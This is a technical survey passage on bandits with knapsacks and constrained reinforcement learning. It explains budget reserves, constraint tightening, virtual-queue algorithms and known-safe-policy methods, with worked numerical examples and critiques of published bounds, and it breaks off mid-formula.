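In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of m actions. It then sees a reward and how much of each of d resources the action used, all measured between 0 and 1. Each action's rewards and resource use follow a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know. Play ends after T rounds, or earlier if total use of some resource exceeds its budget B. The learner keeps the rewards from all rounds before a budget is exceeded.

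For example, a shop may have B items to sell to T customers who arrive one at a time. Its actions are prices, and each sale earns the chosen price and uses one item. If the shop sets its prices too low, it sells out early and earns nothing from the remaining customers.

As in the advertiser example, a mix of actions can do much better than any single action. Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe a problem with d resources and d actions, in which each action earns 1 and uses one unit of its own resource. A learner that repeats one action earns B before that resource runs out, but one that rotates through all d actions can earn dB. The benchmark is therefore the most any mix could earn if every round gave exactly its expected reward and consumption. This total, OPT, is at least the expected reward of any policy that adapts to the remaining budget.

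Suppose T is 10,000 and B is 5,000, and the learner underestimates some costs and uses 0.53 units per round instead of 0.5. It would overshoot the budget by 300 units without a stopping rule. If it has to stop when the budget runs out, it stops after about 9,434 rounds and loses the reward from the last 566.

### Planning on part of the budget

Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, avoid early stopping by planning on a budget of (1 - ε)B. In each round, their learner solves a linear program using the usual high estimates of reward and low estimates of consumption. It finds the mix of actions that maximizes estimated reward while keeping estimated consumption at or below (1 - ε)B/T, then draws its action from that mix.

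Actual consumption can exceed this plan because the estimates are low and because consumption varies randomly around its average. Agrawal and Devanur show that, with high probability, the two effects together add at most εB if

ε = √(γm/B) + γm log(T)/B, with γ = log(mTd/p),

where p is the failure probability the learner accepts. Total consumption is then at most (1 - ε)B + εB = B, and play lasts for all T rounds.

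The main part of this reserve is of order √(mB), which can be much smaller than √(mT). With a small budget, the learner must use little per round, which limits the random variation in total use. If an action uses one unit with probability 0.04, its total use over 10,000 rounds averages 400, with a standard deviation of about 20. At a probability of 0.5, the standard deviation is 50.

Planning on the smaller budget reduces the reward by at most a fraction ε of OPT. Together with the error in the reward estimates, this gives regret of order OPT√(m/B) + √(m OPT), up to logarithmic factors. Badanidiyuru and colleagues had already proved the same rate for an algorithm that plans on the whole budget and stops when the budget runs out. They also showed that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

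The reserve is therefore not necessary for low regret, and it can reduce the expected reward. For example, a learner with a budget of 5,000 units for 10,000 rounds might already know the best mix, which uses one unit per round with probability 0.5. If it plans on the whole budget, it runs out early in about half of runs and loses about 40 rounds on average, or 0.4% of its reward. A reserve of three standard deviations, or 150 units, prevents nearly all early stops but reduces the reward by 3%. The reserve gives the learner a high probability of lasting to the end, which also simplifies the proof.

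### Why the learner knows its margin

The model includes a null action, which uses nothing and earns nothing. For the shop, this means not offering an item to a customer. The allowance per round is B/T, so the null action has a net cost of -B/T on every resource, and the margin is

δ = B/T.

The learner knows B and T before it starts, so it also knows δ.

Playing the null action with probability ε, as in the earlier mixing argument, scales any policy's consumption and reward by 1 - ε. A policy that fits the full budget can therefore fit one smaller by a fraction ε if it gives up the same fraction of its reward. Since ε is a share of the budget here, the tightening per round is εB/T, or εδ.

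Badanidiyuru and colleagues use the same mix to slow a policy that uses its budget too fast. A policy that uses 2B/T per round exhausts its budget halfway through the run. Playing the null action in half the rounds spreads the same consumption and reward over the whole run. They also show that the null action does not make the problem easier. Because the distributions never change, an algorithm can skip its null rounds and take its next real action immediately without losing expected reward.

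Agrawal, Devanur and Li (2015) prove in *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks* that adding x units to a budget of B raises the best attainable reward by at most x × OPT/B. This matches the earlier ceiling on the ideal price, (r* - r_0)/δ, with r_0 = 0 and r* = OPT/T. δ is given but OPT is not, so the learner must either estimate the ceiling or use the looser T/B, which is always valid because OPT cannot exceed T.

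For general convex constraints, Agrawal and Devanur have to assume that some mix of actions satisfies the tightened constraints and still earns close to the original optimum. With knapsack constraints, the null action guarantees that such a mix exists.

### When the reserve uses up the budget

A reserve of order √T is small compared with a budget proportional to T, but it can exceed a smaller budget. The table compares reserves of 3√T and 3√B over 10,000 rounds, where the factor 3 is illustrative. The percentages also give the largest share of OPT that the learner can lose by planning on the reduced budget.

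| Budget B | Margin δ | Reserve of 3√T, as share of B | Reserve of 3√B, as share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 30% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.03 | 100% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 300% | 30% |

With 300 items and a reserve of 3√T, the shop would plan to sell nothing. The reserve in the last column uses up the whole budget only when B falls to 9.

The constants in the theorems make the reserves much larger. With ten actions, one resource, 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 1%, Agrawal and Devanur's formula reserves 48% of a budget of 5,000. For a budget of 1,000, ε is about 1.9, so the reserve would be almost twice the budget. With a million rounds and a budget of 500,000, the formula reserves only 2.6%.

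Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. When B is at most about m, the budget may not allow even one trial of every action, and the lower bound of Badanidiyuru and colleagues is of the same order as OPT. When B is between m and √T, their algorithms can still learn, and only a reserve of order √T prevents them from learning.

Exploration also uses up budget. Agrawal and colleagues study contextual bandits, in which the learner sees information such as a customer's profile before it acts. With K actions and N policies to compare, their learner plans on

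B' = B - T_0 - c√(KT log(TN/p)),

where c is a constant and T_0 is the number of initial rounds in which it acts at random to estimate OPT/B. Each of these rounds can use a full unit. The last term is the reserve against running out early.

The number of exploration rounds is T_0 = (12KT/B) log(dN/p), which increases as the budget shrinks. With five actions, a million rounds and a logarithm of 10, T_0 is 1,200 for a budget of 500,000. Exploration alone could use the whole budget if it were about 24,500. This threshold grows as √T, because setting T_0 = B gives B² = 12KT log(dN/p).

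*Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2015) requires an even larger budget when reward and consumption are linear functions of n features. Its algorithm explores for √T rounds and subtracts √T from the budget to cover what those rounds consume. The estimate of OPT from so few rounds has an error of order nT^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, and the budget must exceed this error. With ten features and a million rounds, nT^(3/4) is about 316,000. The regret bound would be meaningful at budgets of order n√T, or 10,000 in this example, and the paper leaves the range in between as an open problem.

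### A reserve for a target that applies in every round

In some applications, running out of budget early is worse than losing a little reward. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) consider a cloud service that must keep its quality above a target while staying within a fixed computing budget. They define *satisficing regret* as the sum of each round's shortfall in expected reward below a threshold S, with no credit for rounds above it.

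Low ordinary regret does not guarantee low satisficing regret. Suppose the budget is T/2 and the only action besides the null action earns 1 and uses 1 unit of the budget. A learner that alternates between the two earns T/2, the most possible, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if S is 1/4, the learner falls short of S by 1/4 in each of the T/2 null rounds, so its satisficing regret is T/8.

Once the budget runs out, the learner falls short by S in every remaining round. The learner in the earlier example, which knew the best mix, lost 40 rounds on average when T was 10,000. With a million rounds and a budget of 500,000, it would lose about 400. So even a learner that always plays the right mix has satisficing regret that grows as √T unless it keeps a reserve.

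When the underlying knapsack algorithm has regret of order √T, Feng and colleagues subtract 10√(T log(2dT²)) from each budget. The probability of running out early is then at most 1/T. The total shortfall can never exceed T, so running out early adds at most 1 to the expected shortfall.

The learner next looks for a policy that meets the target within the reduced budget:

- It runs the knapsack algorithm for a limited number of rounds and averages the policies that the algorithm used.
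- It mixes in some of the null action, to bring consumption clearly below the reduced allowance.
- It plays the result for as long as a low estimate of its reward stays above S and a high estimate of its consumption stays within the allowance. If either test fails, it starts again with a longer run of the knapsack algorithm.

If the best policy for the real budget beats S by a fixed gap, the expected satisficing regret stays below a constant that depends on the gap but not on T. The reserve reduces the best average reward by at most the tightening per round divided by δ. The run must be long enough for this loss to be small compared with the gap.

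With one resource and a budget of T/2, the formula reserves 87% of the budget at 10,000 rounds, 11% at a million and about 1% at 100 million. For short runs, the proof relies on the shortfall being at most the number of rounds, so the constant may be too large to be useful.

### A reserve for unreliable records

A learner can also overspend undetected if its records of consumption are wrong. In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study an adversary that alters the recorded rewards and consumption. If the records repeatedly show an expensive advertisement as cheap, the learner may keep buying it while its recorded spending stays within budget.

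A learner that knows an upper bound Γ on the total change to the consumption records can plan on an *operating budget* of B - Γ. It switches permanently to the null action when less than one unit of that budget remains, so recorded consumption never exceeds B - Γ. True consumption is at most Γ higher, so it stays within B.

This guarantee holds in every run, whereas a reserve against random variation works only with high probability. But Γ must be at least as large as the true total change, and errors chosen by an adversary need not average out over time. If Γ is too small, the learner can exceed the real budget by up to the difference. By the same scaling argument as before, reducing a budget of 5,000 by a Γ of 200 lowers the best reward by at most 4%.

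### Budgets that can be refilled

In *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) allow actions to add to a resource as well as use it, as when a shop reorders stock or a battery recharges. Their learner controls the remaining amount by favoring mixes of actions that refill the resource when it is low and mixes that spend it when it is high. Its regret grows only as log T, with a constant that depends on the problem.

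A learner that steers its stock needs a much smaller reserve than one that fixes its plan at the start, as a simple random walk shows. Suppose the stock rises or falls by 1 in each round. Without steering, it is typically about 100 from its starting level after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. If the learner instead chooses its mix so that the stock moves back towards a target level by 0.1 per round on average, the stock is typically about 5 from the target, however long the run. Its largest distance from the target over T rounds is around 5 log T, or 46 for 10,000 rounds and 69 for a million.

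Refilling can also increase the margin. Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, study a learner that sees the reward and consumption of every action before it chooses, but does not know what later rounds will bring. Their null action adds at least β units to every resource in each round, which gives a margin of

δ = B/T + β.

When the rounds come from a fixed distribution, regret is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. With an allowance of 0.1 per round, a refill of 0.1 doubles the margin δ and halves this bound. The learner can run without knowing β, but Chiefari and colleagues use β to set the step size that gives this rate.

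Refilling creates a new difficulty with several resources. An action can use a lot of one resource while refilling another, and the price-weighted gain in the second can mask the use of the first. The learner may then exhaust the first resource and have to play the null action until that resource recovers. Chiefari and colleagues prove that the prices in their algorithm stay bounded despite such refills. The algorithm also checks before each round that at least one unit of every resource remains, so it never exceeds a budget.

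## Bandits with general constraints, 2020 to 2022: zero violation after a fixed time

A null action gives the learner a margin when the constraint is a budget, but not when it demands a minimum, such as a fair share of patients for each hospital ward. In 2020 and 2021, Xin Liu, Bin Li, Pengyi Shi and Lei Ying studied bandits that can have both kinds of constraint. They assumed only Slater's condition, with a margin of δ on every constraint. Play continues after a total passes its limit, so the learner can overshoot and then recover. Under their 2021 algorithm, expected cumulative violation is zero in every round after a point that does not depend on the horizon. With one constraint, the proof guarantees this after about 250,000 rounds for δ = 0.5 and 26 million for δ = 0.1. In a simulation with settings that the proof does not cover, that point came within 60 rounds.

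### A constant tightening for assigning jobs

*POND* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that assigns arriving jobs to servers, such as calls to call-center staff. The learner keeps a virtual queue for each constraint and adds the same ε, of order 1/√T, to every queue update. This step comes from the "adaptive virtual queue", a method for controlling Internet congestion that Srisankar Kunniyur and Rayadurgam Srikant published in 2001. The learner achieves regret of order √T and bounded violation.

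Their simulations ran the same learner with and without tightening, using two types of job and four servers. They averaged 500 runs at each of five horizons between 2,500 and 22,500 rounds. Without tightening, the largest capacity violation grew as √T and was about 50 at 10,000 rounds. With ε = 0.5/√T, it was 7. At that horizon ε is 0.005, so subtracting εT predicts a reduction of 50, close to the observed 43. Regret was 323, compared with 536 for a learner that explored briefly and then committed to a fixed plan, which also exceeded a resource limit by 250.

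In the plotted runs, the violation rose before it fell below zero, as expected with a constant tightening. The theorem requires ε ≤ δ/4. With one server, one constraint and all other constants equal to 1, this means T ≥ 64/δ², or at least 6,400 rounds when the margin δ is 0.1.

### The 2021 algorithm, step by step

The 2021 paper by Liu, Li and colleagues replaces ε with a schedule ε_t that shrinks over time, and extends the method to contextual bandits, in which the learner first sees a context, such as a patient's age and medical history. An action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. The learner faces K constraints and, in the main version, sees each action's net cost for the round before it chooses. It therefore has to estimate only the rewards, and the costs can depend on the context and the action in any way.

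Every virtual queue starts at zero. In round t, the learner does the following:

1. It makes a high estimate of each action's reward with LinUCB, a standard method for linear bandits. LinUCB fits the weights to past rewards by least squares, draws a region around the fit that probably contains the true weights, and gives each action the highest reward that any weights in the region would imply. The learner caps this estimate at 1.
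2. It picks the action with the highest value of

   estimated reward - (Q_1 W_1 + … + Q_K W_K)/V_t,

   where Q_k is the virtual queue for constraint k and W_k is the action's net cost on that constraint.
3. It updates each queue to max(Q_k + W_k + ε_t, 0), using the net cost of the action it picked.
4. It observes the reward and refits the weights.

The schedules are

V_t = δK^(1/4)√(2t/3) and ε_t = K^(3/4)√(6/t).

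With one constraint, V_t is about 0.82δ√t and ε_t is about 2.45/√t, so the margin δ appears only in V_t. The optimal dual variable can be as large as 1/δ, and the queue length that produces this value is V_t/δ, or about 0.82√t. Because this length does not depend on δ, a tightening schedule that does not contain δ can cancel it.

A learner that sees the costs before acting has an advantage over the regret benchmark, which chooses from the context alone. Suppose one action earns 1 and has a net cost of either +1 or -0.5, with equal chance, while another earns nothing and has a net cost of -0.25. The benchmark can play the earning action in half the rounds, for an average of 0.5 per round. A learner that sees the costs can play it in every round when its net cost is -0.5 and in 60% of the rounds when its net cost is +1. This earns an average of 0.8 per round and still meets the limit on average.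 Low regret is therefore a weaker guarantee here than in a problem where the learner discovers costs only by acting.

### How regret stays at order √τ

The bounds hold at every round τ up to the horizon. The proof of the regret bound compares the learner with the best policy under the limit tightened by ε_t, and splits the total regret into three main parts.

The loss from tightening is the gap between the best policy for the real limit and the best policy for the tighter one. By the mixing argument, this gap is at most ε_t/δ in round t. With one constraint, the gaps sum to at most 2√6 × √τ/δ, or about 4.9√τ/δ.

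The drift term covers the reward that the learner gives up to keep its queue short. With one constraint, the queue update implies

change in Q²/2 ≤ Q(W + ε_t) + 1 + ε_t².

The learner picked the action with the highest value of V_t times estimated reward minus QW. The best policy for the tighter limit cannot score higher, so

change in Q²/2 ≤ V_t × (learner's estimated reward - benchmark's estimated reward) + Q(benchmark's W + ε_t) + 1 + ε_t².

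The benchmark's expected net cost is at most -ε_t, so the term with Q is at most zero on average. Dividing by V_t and rearranging gives

benchmark's estimated reward - learner's estimated reward ≤ (1 + ε_t²)/V_t - (change in Q²/2)/V_t.

Over the whole run the last terms add up to at most zero, because the queue starts at zero and V_t never decreases. This leaves the sum of 1/V_t, which is at most √6 × √τ/δ, and a constant from ε_t²/V_t.

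The estimation error is the difference between the estimated and true rewards of the actions the learner picked. As in LinUCB without constraints, it is of order d√τ up to logarithmic factors. A fourth part, which accounts for the small chance that the estimates are too low, is at most 1.

In the first 6/δ² rounds ε_t is larger than δ, so no policy meets the tighter limit and the drift argument fails. The proof bounds the extra regret from these rounds by a constant. The complete bound for one constraint is

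regret ≤ 60/δ³ + 9.8√τ/δ + 2 + estimation error.

At δ = 0.5 and 247,000 rounds, the terms containing δ total about 10,200. For four separate actions whose reward weights have a norm of at most 1, the bound on estimation error is about 87,000, so most of the regret bound in this case would remain without any constraint.

### How the violation bound reaches zero

Each queue update adds the net cost and the tightening, and the floor at zero can only make the queue longer. The queue after τ rounds is therefore at least the total net cost plus the total tightening, and so

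expected violation ≤ expected queue length - (ε_1 + … + ε_τ).

The proof then bounds the queue's length from above. From round 24/δ² on, ε_t is at most δ/2, so the strictly feasible policy still meets the tighter limit with a margin of at least δ/2. As with Yu and Neely's queue, this margin makes a long queue shrink, so that above a length of 4(V_t + 1 + ε_t²)/δ, the expected length falls by at least δ/4 per round. Random costs can still push the queue past this level, but a queueing theory lemma that Bruce Hajek published in 1982 limits the expected excess to a constant, here (48/δ) log(16/δ) + 2. For the rounds before 24/δ², the proof assumes the queue grows as fast as possible, which adds at most 24/δ² + 24/δ.

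The part of the limit that grows with time is 4V_τ/δ, or about 3.27√τ. The accumulated tightening grows faster, as 4.90√τ. The difference of 1.63√τ eventually exceeds all the constants, and from then on the bound on violation is zero. Liu, Li and colleagues round 1.63 down to 1 and obtain, for one constraint,

expected violation ≤ (48/δ) log(16/δ) + 24/δ² + 30/δ + 8 - √τ,

or zero once the right-hand side is negative. At δ = 0.5, the constants are 333 + 96 + 60 + 8 = 497, and √τ reaches 497 after about 247,000 rounds.

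| Margin δ | Rounds until ε_t ≤ δ/2 | Sum of the constants | Rounds until the bound is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 497 | 247,000 |
| 0.25 | 384 | 1,310 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 5,144 | 26.5 million |
| 0.01 | 240,000 | 278,000 | 78 billion |

For small margins δ, the waiting time grows as 1/δ⁴. It also rises steeply with the number of constraints, and adding a second one raises the waiting time in the first row to 3.2 million rounds. After 10,000 rounds with one constraint and a margin of 0.5, the theorem still allows a violation of 397.

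Some of this wait comes from the proof, since keeping the factor 1.63 and the smaller, unrounded constants reduces 247,000 to about 90,000. The schedule is also more cautious than an easy problem requires. Suppose the advertiser with a margin of 0.4 and an ideal price of 0.6 knows its true rewards and costs. At round 10,000, V_t is 32.7, so the queue is about 0.6 × 32.7 = 20, and without tightening the advertiser would be about 20 over its limit. The schedule's tightening totals 486 by then, so the advertiser ends about 467 under the limit. It loses 0.6 in reward for each unspent unit, for a total regret of 280. A total tightening of 20 would have been enough and would have reduced the reward by 12.

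These bounds are on the expected total. For the realized total, the explicit constants in the proof apply from about 8 million rounds when δ = 0.5 and there is one constraint. By then, the probability of being over the limit in a given round is less than one in a trillion.

### What the simulations tested

Liu, Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with the one in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020). That paper requires the policy's expected cost to be within the limit in every round, with high probability over the whole run. Its learner needs to know one safe action from the start. It uses high estimates of both reward and cost, and considers only policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. It relies on these high cost estimates for caution instead of tightening the limit.

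High cost estimates can rule out the best policy for a long time. To compensate, the learner multiplies the bonus it adds to each reward estimate by 1 + 2/δ, where δ is here the margin of the known safe action. The factor is 5 for a margin of 0.5 and 11 for a margin of 0.2. With this larger bonus, some mix of the best policy and the safe action has an estimated reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward. Regret is then of order √T/δ for a fixed number of actions. With linear rewards and costs, the learner must find the best policy in the safe set in every round, which can be a hard optimization problem, while the primal-dual learner only has to compare one score per action. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) presents the same algorithm with the same safe policy set.

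The comparison used the version for separate actions, which Pacchiano and colleagues call OPB and Liu, Li and colleagues call OPA, because it is easy to compute. There were four actions, with the following average rewards and costs:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both learners kept within the limit, and the primal-dual learner had much lower regret. The limit was 0.5, and no action has an average cost above 0.5, so the best policy is to play action 4 in every round, as it would be without a constraint. The test therefore mainly compares how much the two learners explore, and OPB explores more because of its enlarged bonuses. Pacchiano and colleagues had also lowered the limit in their own tests, as far as 0.2, and found that OPB's regret rose.

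For this test Liu, Li and colleagues set V_t = √t and ε_t = 6/√t by hand, independently of the margin δ. The theorem's formula for V_t would give √t only if δ were 1.22, but the paper assumes that δ is at most 1. The tightening ε_t is about 2.4 times as large as the theorem's, but it matters only early on, because action 4 has a net cost of -0.3 and ε_t falls to 0.3 at round 400. After that, playing action 4 satisfies even the tightened limit.

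The limits in the hospital test do bind. Each of the six wards had a capacity limit, a nursing resource limit and a fairness limit, which set a minimum share of patients. Over horizons from 2,500 to 62,500 rounds, regret was low and violation at the end was zero. In one run of 10,000 rounds, which the paper presents as representative, violation reached zero after 32 rounds for capacity, 50 for fairness and 54 for nursing resources.

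The schedules were again set by hand, with V_t = 4√t and ε_t = 1/√t. For 18 constraints, the theorem's ε_t is about 21/√t, and no margin up to 1 would give V_t = 4√t. The published limits also leave no margin, because the third ward has a capacity of 0.175 patients per round and a minimum share of 0.175. With one patient per round, it must receive exactly 17.5% of them, so Slater's condition fails if these figures are exact. The algorithm can still work because tightening lengthens the ward's capacity and fairness queues equally, and the two have opposite effects on the ward's score. But a ward that receives whole patients cannot match 17.5% exactly in every round, so the reported zeros cannot mean that this ward met both limits throughout the rest of the run.

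The short times suggest that the method works well in practice, but they do not confirm the theorem's waiting time, which is far longer and applies to a different tightening schedule. The 2020 comparison is still the clearest test of tightening itself, because only ε changed.

### When the learner sees costs only after acting

Liu, Li and colleagues cover this case for one constraint whose expected cost is a linear function of d features. The learner makes a high estimate of each action's reward and, in the same way, a low estimate of its cost. It uses the cost estimate both to choose actions and to update the queue.

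The queue now tracks estimated costs, which tend to be below the true ones. The proof bounds the total difference by about 5d√τ log(1 + T), and the tightening has to cancel this as well as the queue. The schedule becomes

ε_t = 4d log(1 + T)/√t,

with V_t larger by a similar factor. Regret is still of order √τ for fixed d and δ, up to logarithmic factors, but the constant in front of 1/δ³ now grows as d⁴ log⁴ T.

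The waiting time now grows with the horizon, as log² T, and is much longer. With four features, a margin of 0.5 and a horizon of a billion rounds, the bound reaches zero after about 450 million rounds, compared with 247,000 when the learner sees the costs first. The tightening starts so high that it takes about 430 million rounds to fall to 0.016, while the main schedule reaches that level in about 23,000.

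### Kernelized bandits

Zhou and Ji drop the assumption that reward and cost are linear. In a *kernelized* bandit, the action is a point x, such as a setting of a machine, and the expected reward f(x) and net cost g(x) are unknown functions. The learner assumes that nearby points have similar values. A *kernel* specifies how similar, and bounds B and G limit how large and irregular the two functions can be. The learner uses a Gaussian process to compute a prediction and an uncertainty for every point from its past observations. Bayesian optimization commonly uses the same model to tune expensive systems.

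The learner chooses points and updates its dual variable as described earlier. It caps the dual variable at ρ, which must be at least 4B/δ, and sets V = G√T/ρ. When ρ = 4B/δ, V is proportional to δ√T, as in the algorithm of Liu, Li and colleagues.

The rates depend on the *information gain* γ, which measures how much T observations can reveal about the functions. For a linear kernel in d dimensions, γ is of order d log T. Taking the larger γ of the two kernels, and treating B, G and the noise level as constants, Zhou and Ji prove that without tightening

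- regret is of order γ√T + √T/δ;
- cumulative violation is of order γ√T.

Both hold with high probability in a single run, for the expected costs of the actions that the learner chose.

Their proof bounds violation without following the length of a queue. It starts from an inequality of the form

regret + ρS ≤ E,

where S is the cumulative violation and E is of order ργ√T when δ is at most 1. Regret can be negative, so this alone does not limit S. Mahdavi and colleagues had to allow for regret as low as -FT in the same situation, which led to their T^(3/4). Slater's condition gives a much better limit, because a learner can gain at most the ideal price λ for each unit it overspends, so regret is at least -λS. The advertiser that always buys the advertisement shows the limiting case: it overspends by 6,000 at an ideal price of 0.6 and has a regret of exactly -3,600. Substituting this into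 the inequality gives

(ρ - λ)S ≤ E.

The ideal price is at most 2B/δ, half the ceiling, so S is at most 2E/ρ.

To make violation bounded or zero, Zhou and Ji add a constant ε to the estimated net cost in the price update. As before, ε = C/√T cancels an overshoot of C√T. Rewards lie between -B and B, so by the mixing argument the tightening reduces total reward by at most 2BTε/δ, or 2BC√T/δ. Since C contains γ, the added regret is of order γ√T/δ. This grows with T at the same rate as before, but 1/δ now also multiplies the information gain.

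The learner needs δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to cap the dual variable and to keep ε at or below δ/2. Tightening by ε = δ/2 leaves only half the margin, so the optimal dual variable can be twice as large, and the same proof would need a cap of 8B/δ instead of 4B/δ.

This proof covers several ways of exploring. The learner can use high estimates of reward and low estimates of cost, as LinUCB does. It can also use Thompson sampling, which draws a random function that fits the data and acts as if it were true. Zhou and Ji prove their result for Thompson sampling only when a single action is optimal. This condition often fails in constrained problems, where the best policy may be a mix of actions. They therefore propose a third method that also works for mixes. In each round, it draws one random number per function and shifts the estimate at every point by that number times the uncertainty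 at that point.

Their experiments compare these learners with StageOpt and SGP-UCB, two methods that try to keep every single action safe and need a safe action to start from. The new learners had similar or lower regret. Cumulative violation was zero for every method, so Zhou and Ji counted the rounds in which the chosen action exceeded the limit:

| Test | Rounds over the limit |
|---|---|
| Random functions on 100 points | at most 5 of 10,000 |
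| Readings of 41 light sensors | 0 with high and low estimates; 38 of 1,000 on average with the new method |
| Prices of 29 stocks | 47 of 10,000 with high and low estimates; 21 with the new method |

These results provide little evidence about tightening, since Zhou and Ji report no value of ε for them. The sensor experiment is also a weak test of whether the learner can satisfy the constraint. The goal was to find the sensor with the highest average reading, subject to the reading being at least half the maximum. The best sensor always meets this constraint, so a learner that ignored it would eventually satisfy it anyway.

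### A gap in queue proofs with estimated costs

Zhou and Ji also point out a difficulty in proofs that combine estimated costs with a virtual queue. Hajek's lemma requires the queue to shrink on average, conditional on its current length, whenever that length is large. Proving this requires the estimated cost of the strictly feasible policy to be no higher than its true cost, which holds with high probability over all possible histories. But the queue and the cost estimates come from the same history. An unusually long queue may result from unusually high past costs, which may also make the estimates too high. The high-probability guarantee over all histories therefore need not hold for the histories that produced a long queue.

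The main version of Liu, Li and colleagues' algorithm avoids the disputed step because the learner uses the current round's actual costs, which are independent of the past. But their proof for costs that the learner sees only after acting includes that step. It conditions on the current queue and estimates, then applies a probability that holds only without that condition. The waiting time of 450 million rounds depends on this proof.

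As a repair, Zhou and Ji recommend setting aside the unlikely histories in which some estimate is wrong. In all the others, the estimated cost of the strictly feasible policy is at most its true cost in every round, so the queue shrinks whenever it is long, regardless of what made it long. The bound on violation then holds with high probability instead of in expectation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had already used this approach in 2021 for constrained Markov decision processes, where the learner must estimate both the costs of its actions and how they change the state.

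## Reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics, 2021 to 2022

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a policy's expected cost depends on the states its actions lead to, not only on the actions themselves as in a bandit problem. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities therefore cannot tell in advance whether a policy is safe. Three papers from 2021 gave algorithms that reduce violation from order √K over K episodes to a constant or zero. Of the four algorithms, one requires a known safe policy, two require a known margin, and one requires neither but needs a very long run. Two of the proofs require billions of episodes or more, even for a small problem.

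### Estimating where actions lead

Suppose a delivery robot makes 10 moves per episode and incurs a cost of 1 for each move in a crowded corridor. Taking a shortcut has no cost itself, but with probability 0.2 it leads into the crowd for the remaining 9 moves, so its expected cost is 1.8. If the robot estimates that probability as 0.1 from its data, it estimates the expected cost as 0.9, so an error of 0.1 in the probability causes an error of 0.9 in the expected cost.

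In a problem with S states and H steps per episode, each of the S estimated next-state probabilities may be off by β, and each error can change later costs by up to H. The estimate of the immediate cost may also be off by β. The first two algorithms below therefore adjust the estimated cost of every action by (1 + HS)β, where β shrinks as 1/√n after n visits. With 10 states and 10 steps, 1 + HS is 101, and 100 of that comes from the unknown transitions.

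Net cost and the margin δ now refer to the expected total cost of an episode. The mixing argument still works because some single policy always has the same expected reward and cost as choosing at random between two policies before each episode. With rewards of up to 1 per step, tightening the limit by ε reduces the best reward by at most Hε/δ per episode.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta analyzed four learners that do not tighten the constraints. With A actions, regret and violation are both at most of order H²√(S³AK). All four learners use optimistically low estimates of cost. Two of them solve a linear program before each episode, and their bounds hold for positive violation. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier instead, which takes less computation, but their bounds cover only cumulative violation. *Ensuring Safety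 in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) notes that a later primal-dual method by Ghosh and colleagues bounds positive violation at the same √K rate.

### OptPess-LP: starting from a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave one algorithm for a learner that knows a strictly safe policy and another for a learner that knows only that one exists. The first, *OptPess-LP*, takes the safe policy and its expected cost as inputs. Before each episode it does the following:

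1. It estimates rewards, costs and transitions from all earlier episodes, and adds (1 + HS)β to the estimated cost of every action.
2. It computes the safe policy's cost under these high estimates. If the result is more than δ/2 above the policy's true cost, it plays the safe policy.
3. Otherwise it solves a linear program. Among all policies whose high cost estimate is within the limit, it plays the one with the highest estimated reward.

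With a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, every estimate stays within its error range for the whole run. The high estimate of a policy's cost is then at least its true cost, so every policy the learner plays is safe. Violation is zero in every episode, including the first, not just on average. The guarantee covers each policy's expected cost, so the actual cost in a single episode can still exceed the limit.

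The added cost tightens the constraint in place of a fixed ε. It is large for policies the learner has rarely tried and small for those it has tried often.

As in Pacchiano and colleagues' bandit algorithm, high cost estimates can make the best policy look unsafe, and a larger reward bonus compensates for this. If the estimates raise the best policy's cost by D, the learner can still give it a share of at least

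δ / (δ + 2D)

in a mix with the safe policy. With a margin of 1 and D = 0.5, that share is one half. The bonus on reward estimates is 1 + 4H/δ times the amount the learner adds to costs.

For margins up to 1, regret is at most of order

(H³/δ)√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. Take 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, out of a largest possible episode cost of 10. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the trivial one of 10 per episode only after about 105 million episodes.

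### How long the learner stays with the safe policy

The wait in this example can be roughly estimated from the second step of the algorithm. The learner can leave the safe policy once the added cost, summed over the 10 steps, is below 0.5. At 95% confidence and with a planned run of 10 billion episodes, this takes about 150 million episodes if the safe policy always passes through the same states, and about 1.5 billion if it visits all 10 states equally often.

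Exploration remains slow after that. An action the learner has never tried carries an added cost of about 615, so with 0.5 of room below the limit, the linear program can give it a probability of at most about 1 in 1,200.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found this problem in *DOPE* when they implemented OptPess-LP, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues had published without experiments. Regret grew linearly with the number of episodes for a long time because the learner chose the safe policy for long stretches. Bura and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the arithmetic above supports their finding.

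Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the high cost estimates. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to rewards, as OptPess-LP does, and plans with the most favorable transition probabilities that fit the data. Its regret bound is smaller by a factor of √S, about 3 in the example, with the same zero violation and dependence on 1/δ. In their simulations, it clearly outperformed the earlier methods.

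A learner with a known safe policy does not have to play it alone at the start. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes it with an exploratory policy from the first episode. If the exploratory policy's high cost estimate is w, the limit is α and the safe policy's cost is b, a weight of

(w - α) / (w - b)

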